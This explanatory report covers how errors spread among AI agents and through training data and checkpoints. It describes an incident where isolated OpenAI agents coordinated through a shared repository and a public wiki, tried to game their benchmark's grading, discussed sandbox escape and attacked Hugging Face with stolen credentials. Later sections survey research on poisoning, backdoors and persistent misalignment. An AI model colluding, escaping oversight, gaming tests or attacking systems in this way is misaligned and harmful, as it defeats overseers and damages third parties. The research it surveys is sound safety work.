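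The table gives the share of runs on three frameworks that ended without the false claim in the result. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, so their number indicates cost.

| Protection | All false claims | Disguised claims only | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 101 | 13,200 |
| Fast setting | 89% | 86% | 150 | 20,800 |
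| Balanced setting | 93% | 90% | 179 | 30,900 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 215 | 56,300 |

The improvement from 32% to at least 89% is relative to teams that used self-review. In a separate test, teams with no defence avoided the error in only 2.2% of runs. The 32% overstates how well self-review works, because it includes plain claims, which rarely spread anyway. An agent that believes a claim has little reason to remove it from its own message, and self-review was almost useless against claims disguised as policy or security fixes.

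Switching from the fast setting to the balanced one gave about two-thirds of the improvement that switching to strict gave, and used less than a third of the extra tokens. This fits the earlier result about coordinators, because the balanced setting concentrates on agents with a large fan-out.

The researchers also removed parts of the defence to learn which ones mattered. When the software still detected false claims but no longer blocked them, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, hardly better than with no defence. When it no longer split messages into single claims, 40% of runs ended without the error. Even the full defence worked poorly in some cases. In LangGraph, the strict setting protected only 45% of runs on general-knowledge questions from a false security fix, and the fast setting protected only 20% of runs on data-analysis tasks from a false company policy.

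## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about spread among agents?

The teams in those experiments had three or four agents, and their developers wanted them to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

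OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on August 26, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. They reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

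The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found several errors in its work and expect they missed others, so many of their detailed counts are estimates.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent in the test receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

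Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw named in the instructions gave no way to reach the data. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%).

All the sandboxes fetched software packages from the same repository, and agents looking for a way around their tasks noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the repository. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and six hours after the request, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the repository as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

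Part of this growth came from OpenAI's launch schedule, because many agents joined after the company launched new batches on July 10 and 11. The curve therefore does not show how quickly agents recruited each other.

On July 10, an agent posted login credentials for Hugging Face it had found on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that exposed private data on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent repeated the attack and posted the result. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues base the higher figure on 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

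The adoption probability depends heavily on which agents one counts. It was above 0.9 among those 533 agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of all the agents launched ever used the board, and no more than 3.5% joined the attack.

### Where one agent's work reached hundreds

All the agents could read the repository, so every message in it had a potentially huge fan-out. Material also stayed there after the agents that wrote it had stopped running. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access to it. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, so the earlier work had passed from one model to another through the stored files.

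The posted credentials were a second point of amplification because any number of agents could use each one. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. One agent, running on GPT-5.6, took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

A made-up calculation illustrates why posting them mattered so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding working credentials. If they work alone, an average of 1.2 agents will have credentials. If they share a board, the chance that at least one agent finds some is

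1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and then all 1,200 have them, for an average of about 840. Unlike the shared component in the earlier example, which left the average unchanged, the board raises it 700-fold, because each of the 1,200 agents can still make a discovery and each discovery can reach all the others.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined the board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became a coordinator, assigning work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, falling from about 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11. These percentages are uncertain because the investigators had to combine two ways of counting assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

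This agent had less control than the coordinators in the team experiments, because other agents sent about 90% of the assignments. It mostly organised research into cheating on the test, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

### A false belief about the grading

The agents also shared a mistaken belief about how they would be graded. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they believed the grading software would examine how they got each answer and reject these. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the imaginary check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that check.

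Agents took the belief from the published paper about ExploitGym, which any of them could read, and the founder also passed it to the coordinator when handing over its work.

Other mistakes on the board didn't last as long. Some agents thought that memory errors were causing their sandboxes to restart, until others reported restarts without any memory problem. One agent wrongly predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly pointed out the error. Agents could observe restarts for themselves, but they had almost no way to observe the grading, because an agent stops running once it submits an answer. Agents that share a board may therefore be good at correcting only the errors they can test.

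### Contagion or a common cause?

Agents that run on the same model and face the same kind of impossible task might behave alike without influencing each other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes an epidemic model of such incidents. It points out that when agents converge on one board, this alone doesn't show how they found it. They may have had a hidden channel or common inputs, or they may have discovered the board independently.

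The evidence favours a common cause, rather than spread between agents, as the reason boards appeared. On July 6, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the repository, erasing an earlier board. Testing resumed the next day, and by the night of July 8 agents had created two new boards about five hours apart. The founder of the larger board didn't know about the other, and neither founder could have learned the idea from the erased messages.

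The agents may have learned to leave each other notes in training. OpenAI found that they had been doing so during training runs since May, and that training had reinforced the habit in the research model. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to leave notes. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

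The transcripts show both independent invention and copying. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first. Later, another agent looked at a mailbox that was seven minutes old, called it a "new convention" and made one for itself.

The timing of the attack is much harder to explain by a common cause. The 533 agents had the same models and the same kinds of task before July 11, when only about a fifth of those on the board were working on Hugging Face, so neither can explain why hundreds more switched to it within hours. On the morning of July 11, agents posted evidence of a successful attack. For 533 agents, a rise from 20% to 90% means about 370 more participants. Participation grew over several hours as agents posted further results, so no single message accounts for the whole increase.

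The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
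| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' most common reasons for joining the attack came from their own tasks, and only a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. The table probably understates the influence of messages, because it shows why agents joined but not how they learned there was an attack to join. An agent that wanted to pass its own test still needed another agent's post to know that the attack worked.

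Common causes can also make contagion stronger. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the improvised boards grew out of this training. Copies of one model share the same inclination to cooperate, so a message that persuades one copy is likely to persuade many others. In the formula, this raises q for all readers at once. One agent cited both its own situation and its peers' behavior as reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

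Persuasion did not always work. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another objected to a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such cases were rare. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

This evidence does not show what percentage of the attack was due to contagion. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from agents that used the board, so they could not compare them with agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board. They also could not run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

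### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including all eleven identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack had produced little that helped the agents deal with the grading. On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

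The fall in activity is therefore poor evidence that this kind of spread stops on its own, or that agents eventually correct each other. OpenAI did not stop the attack either. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about related activity on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using the repository as a message board, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI noticed the later activity on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, new agents had found the board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had developed. Stronger isolation might have prevented the exchange, but erasing the first board delayed it by only a few days.

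### An earlier board on a public wiki

Agents had also used a public wiki as a message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages posted on the German wiki over six weeks under 3,700 names. The agents exchanged test answers and suggestions for escaping their sandboxes. The number of agents is unknown because one agent can use several names.

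The agents' link to OpenAI rests partly on how they identified themselves, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them only as "believed to be OpenAI's". But according to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

Software developer Simon Willison's timeline begins on May 24, more than six weeks before the board in the Hugging Face incident. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents noticed and made backup copies. Activity fell to zero on June 22, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down", Willison writes, and resumed briefly on July 1.

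## How do errors pass from one model to the next through training data?

During training, OpenAI's agents seem to have picked up the habit of leaving each other notes. Habits learned in training are stored in a model's weights, so they are present in every conversation that runs on those weights. If a developer then trains another model on the first model's text, the second model can pick up the habit and expose all its users to it.

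Model-written text enters training data in several ways. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one because the small model is cheaper to run. Developers also generate data when real data is hard to get, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out. Many have a model answer a large number of questions, then train that model or its successor on the best answers. Developers who collect web pages also collect model output, because models now write much of what appears on the web. Developers can inspect the data they generate and record which model wrote it, but nobody has such a record for the web.

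Fan-out happens at two levels here. A flawed dataset reaches every model trained on it, and each of those models carries the flaw into all its conversations. If three models are trained on the dataset and each has a million conversations a day, F is three million conversations a day. Even if the flaw shows in only one conversation in a thousand, it affects 3,000 conversations a day.

### OpenAI's goblins

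In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase alarmed nobody, because using these words in metaphors is harmless.

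The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were especially common in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It gave 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which means it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

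The instructions explained only part of this. During this kind of training, software gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words.

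That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as goblins and gremlins became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
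4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and uses the word even more readily.

The habit can also move to a different model at step 4. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

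OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

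The case is good evidence that a habit can outlast its source, but weaker evidence about how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from copied text. A reward can change a model's behaviour outside the situation it was meant for, even if nobody reuses the model's answers as training data, and GPT-5.5 may have trained with the same faulty reward before OpenAI removed it. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the copied text, OpenAI would have needed a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples, and it reported none.

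### Traits in data that never mentions them

Anyone can search a dataset for the word "goblin", but some traits can apparently pass through data in which a reader would notice no trace of them. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues reported this in a 2025 preprint and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026, as Hughes notes in Live Science.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models. They told the teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it often answered "cat".

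Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether training on thousands of number lists could change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher. They trained other students on numbers from the same model without the preference. Those students became worse at ordinary language to a similar degree but did not acquire the preference.

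The effect can be large. In tests by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a copy of itself that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, and the Qwen models trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers.

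Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the student and the teacher starting from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher love cats also slightly shifts its other outputs, including its numbers. Training then pulls the student's numbers toward the teacher's. Because the student starts with the weights the teacher had before the change, the adjustments that shift its numbers overlap with the ones that made the teacher love cats.

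A simplified version of the mathematics is short. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and d, measured by their dot product, is

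d · (η JᵀJd) = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student had different weights, its own matrix would replace Jᵀ in the step, so the product would no longer be a square and nothing would guarantee an overlap. The argument covers only small steps, though, and a student that moves toward the teacher overall won't necessarily pick up any particular trait.

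### When traits reach a different model

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. The preference passed weakly when the extra set was very small or very large, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight in the model. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers named them in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening line it had seen in training. They found no effect with Llama 3.1.

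LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues trained every weight of a Pythia model and the preference still carried over. That model is tiny by current standards, with 160 million weights, so both results may be right for the models tested.

Tang and colleagues also tested which kinds of similarity matter. They used two families of models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions that differ in known ways. In the table, "initial weights" are a model's random weights before any training. A run counts as a transfer if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

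| Student compared with teacher | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
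| OLMo: different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A preference can therefore reach an unrelated model, but much less often and much more weakly than a related one. The medians exclude runs with no transfer, so the typical rise between families is smaller than 2.5 points. In Pythia, initial weights mattered more than data order, whereas in OLMo, shared data mattered slightly more than shared initial weights.

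Results in larger models are similar. When *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained a Llama student on the Qwen teacher's million lists, the student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher learned to count letters in words, then answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student that started as the same Qwen model and trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in another version of the experiment. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could reach 80.9% when the researchers taught it to count letters directly, so it was able to learn the skill.

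Experiments with number lists probably understate the risk of a trait passing between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed from one family to another through ordinary prose, which most distillation uses.

Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36% of the preference, but Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92%, so developers can't count on removing a trait by scrambling the data.

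Checking the text is also not always enough. In some kinds of distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also passed from teacher to student this way, and with less training. When they removed animal names from the teacher's probabilities, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear.

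In the formula, q is highest when a developer trains a model on the output of the same model or a close relative. Many companies do something like this when they train a new version on their own models' answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 and found signs that each could pick up traits from the other's text, though the effect was weaker with number lists.

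### Repeated copying and model collapse

Training on a model's output can also take things away. Suppose the retailer has 100 customer emails, one of which is about a damaged gift. A model learns this mix perfectly and writes 100 new emails. A second model learns only from those, writes another 100, and so on. The chance that none of the first 100 new emails is about a damaged gift is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

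and once the subject is gone, no later model can bring it back. After ten rounds, the chance that it has gone is about 84%. In the other 16% of cases, it has grown to about 6 emails in 100, so on average its share hasn't changed. Every model in this chain was perfect, and the variety disappeared only because each one learned from a limited sample.

Real models add errors beyond those caused by limited samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes these to models that cannot represent the data fully and to training that fails to find the best weights.

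Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models degrade when trained on their own output, an effect they called model collapse. According to the summary in *RAG Collapse* (2026), the models' responses became less and less varied, and the models eventually produced text unlike the original data.

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), added each model's output to the original data instead of replacing the old data each time. Collapse no longer occurred. The paper argues that this is closer to reality, where new text joins old text.

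The retailer's emails show why it helps. If every model trains on the whole pile of real and generated emails, the original message about the damaged gift never leaves. Its share can still drift, but each new batch is a smaller part of the pile and moves the share less. With replacement, every round adds about the same variance. With accumulation, the batch that brings the pile to k batches adds only 1/k² as much, and

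1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … ≈ 0.64

so the total stays below what a single round of replacement would add. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of the share is about 3 percentage points with replacement and 0.7 with accumulation. It never exceeds 0.8 however long the process continues.

Later work has qualified the reply without overturning it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model can still end up worse with accumulated synthetic data than with real data alone. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up in diffusion models, which are common in image generation, when fresh real data made up only 10% of each round's training data.

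Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at a high value has collapsed only under the second definition.

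As of late 2026, collapse looks avoidable for a developer who keeps enough real data and checks the data that models add. It is harder to avoid with data collected from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the remedies rely on the developer controlling the loop, knowing which model generated the data, or having correct answers to compare it with. Someone who collects web pages may have none of these advantages.

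In model collapse, errors compound along a chain of models. This becomes a fan-out problem only when many developers train models on the same generated text. Keeping old data also doesn't remove a particular false statement, because it preserves a single wrong refund period just as it preserves a single email about a damaged gift.

### A few hundred bad documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a very large training set would dilute the effect of a few bad documents. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

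At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest dataset, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

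In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

A public web page could therefore have a very large fan-out. If the number of documents an attacker needs does not grow with the dataset, the same 250 pages could affect every developer who collects them. It is less clear whether they would do serious harm. Anthropic cautions that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that the result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

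*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned documents making up 0.1%, and then gave them the usual later training on clean data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

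These models needed far more than 250 documents, though. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut that to 2,500, using the weaker trigger, the success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%, in a single training run. That is still ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, which suggests that the number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data and so could not test whether the number stays constant as datasets grow.

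The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, but *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent link across 12 fine-tuned models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights. Attacks using ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning set, succeeded 38.8% of the time on average.

Most errors in training data are not attacks, and size seems to offer more protection against those. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without aiming at any particular behaviour. They found that the loss of overall quality followed a power law,

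Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in a standard measure of prediction error, ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it trains. Here the share matters, so adding clean text helps. The likely reason for the contrast is competition. If a few web pages give the wrong refund period, many others give the right one. But if a phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, no clean page teaches the model to respond to it differently.

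Adding clean examples to bad training data can even strengthen the bad data's effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, each with an instruction to care only about passing. When they gave the trained model the same instruction, 7% of its responses were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they diluted the cheating examples with clean ones that had an ordinary instruction, until only 20% of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16%. The rate under an ordinary instruction didn't change.

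The researchers' explanation is that the original data always paired the cheating with the special instruction, so the model did not learn to connect the two. The clean examples supplied a contrast, from which the model learned to misbehave when given the instruction. A developer who tested each dataset separately could find both harmless and still get a flawed model from the mixture.

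## What happens when many models share one flawed checkpoint or training pipeline?

A model that starts from another model's checkpoint inherits its flaws directly, whereas a model trained on another's text has to learn them from examples. Suppose a retailer downloads a free checkpoint and fine-tunes it on old support chats. Its assistant starts with all of the parent model's weights, including any flaws the parent's developer introduced. Every other company that builds an assistant from the same checkpoint starts with the same flaws.

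Models can also share a flaw without sharing a checkpoint. AI companies reuse training software from one model to the next, so a single bug in it can affect several models.

### What a descendant keeps

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, runs the largest public collection of checkpoints. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, sorted the models there that derive from others into four main kinds:

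- Fine-tuned models (about 244,000): further training changed the parent's own weights.
- Adapters (270,000): small sets of extra weights, like those that LoRA trains.
- Quantized models (125,000): software rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory.
- Merges (14,000): software combines the weights of several models without any training.

About 60% of these are adapters or quantized copies. An adapter runs on top of an unaltered parent, so it can mask a fault but not remove it. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour while using less memory and compute, so it probably preserves most faults too, although rounding could disrupt a fault that depends on tiny differences between weights. Merging a faulty model with a sound one should dilute the fault, but how much depends on how they are merged.

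Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights, but much of the old behaviour seems to remain underneath. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested what happens when intermediate results from an original model are fed into the later layers of its fine-tuned descendant. Those layers could still process them, and most of the safety-trained models tested returned to the original's unwanted behaviour. This requires access to the insides of both models, so an ordinary user couldn't do it by typing a question.

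### How often faults survive further training

Several teams have planted a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data to measure whether the fault survives. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the fault makes a model reveal its confidential instructions. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested models that reason without writing out the steps, and *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a model that classifies text as positive or negative.

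| Experiment | Clean training after the fault | How often the trigger still worked |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaBackdoor* | An unrelated task (sorting news stories) | about 40% |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | Small training steps | 99–100% |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | Larger training steps | 0–69% |
| *Inject Once Survive Later* | Robot tasks, simulated and real | 80–95% |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks* | A similar task with finer ratings | 100% |

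The survival rate, which is part of q in the formula, can vary for the same fault. The same backdoor survived almost perfectly or disappeared, depending on how large the training steps were. Many developers prefer small steps because large ones can damage the abilities they chose the parent for.

Accidental flaws probably survive less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers designed most of these faults to last. An older design survived only 32% to 39% of the time in the robot experiments. But developers can look for a backdoor only if they suspect one, and ordinary tests give them no reason for suspicion. After fine-tuning, the faulty model in *MetaBackdoor* sorted 91.55% of news stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that started from a clean parent.

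Hu and colleagues poisoned the early training of agents and tracked the fault through each later stage. The fault emerged when the models learned the format agents use to issue commands. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, sometimes reduced it modestly.

A fault is much easier to suppress when the developer knows about it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had picked option E. The faulty version of GPT-OSS-20B switched to the planted answer on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right, compared with 26.1% for the original model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of correct behaviour cut the faulty model's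 rate to 5.9%, and a new method, in which the model practises recovering from half-finished bad answers, cut it to 2.0%.

The repair method matters, though. Reinforcement learning alone left a smaller Qwen model cheating on 74.8% of questions and nearly halved its accuracy on questions without hints. Repairs can also wear off. When He and colleagues trained the repaired models further, simple fine-tuning had often left the fault easy to reactivate. Their own method lasted longer in most settings, but not all.

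A repair also helps only the repaired model and any models later built from it. If the retailer finds and fixes a flaw in its assistant, the models other companies built from the same checkpoint still have that flaw.

A repaired model may pass its tests while still having the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could look well behaved on the standard questions, but they still gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the original training, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code misbehaved on at most about 2% of the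 standard questions. When the coding cue was added, the model trained on the 90% mixture misbehaved 43.3% of the time.

Routine training can strengthen an inherited fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used seven methods to train 108 models with known faults to respond similarly to related inputs. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and the broad misbehaviour that comes from training on insecure code, but they increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

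### How many models descend from one checkpoint

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) started from 3,859 AI applications and traced the families of the models they used, which included 109,211 models. Only 161 original models accounted for 98,436 of these (90.1%), an average of about 610 each, and 26 had more than 1,000 descendants. Most families stopped within two generations, but one chain ran to 40. Because the sample started with models that applications already used, it probably leaves out many obscure ones.

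Wei and colleagues covered the whole site. In February 2026 it held 2.56 million models, of which about 685,000 had a recorded parent or child. Among models with at least five direct children, the number of children roughly followed a power law, which implies

P(at least k children) ≈ (k / 5)^−0.92

About 12% of these models should therefore have at least 50 children, 1.4% at least 500, and 0.17% at least 5,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of children makes models only about eight times rarer, so the largest families together contain more children than the smaller ones. The average fan-out depends mostly on a few hubs, as it does with the popular passages in a document collection.

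The largest connected group in the same study contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, but no single checkpoint has that many descendants. The group includes BERT, GPT-2 and a Qwen model, which different organisations trained separately. Their families are connected because some models have several parents. A flaw in GPT-2 would not reach a model that descends only from Qwen.

Most known flaws are not in hubs, either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, many for file formats that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. Only 136 (0.8%) had fine-tuned children. Those 136 had 419 children in total, and four of them accounted for 206. The scanner had flagged only 43 of the children, although it may not have examined them all.

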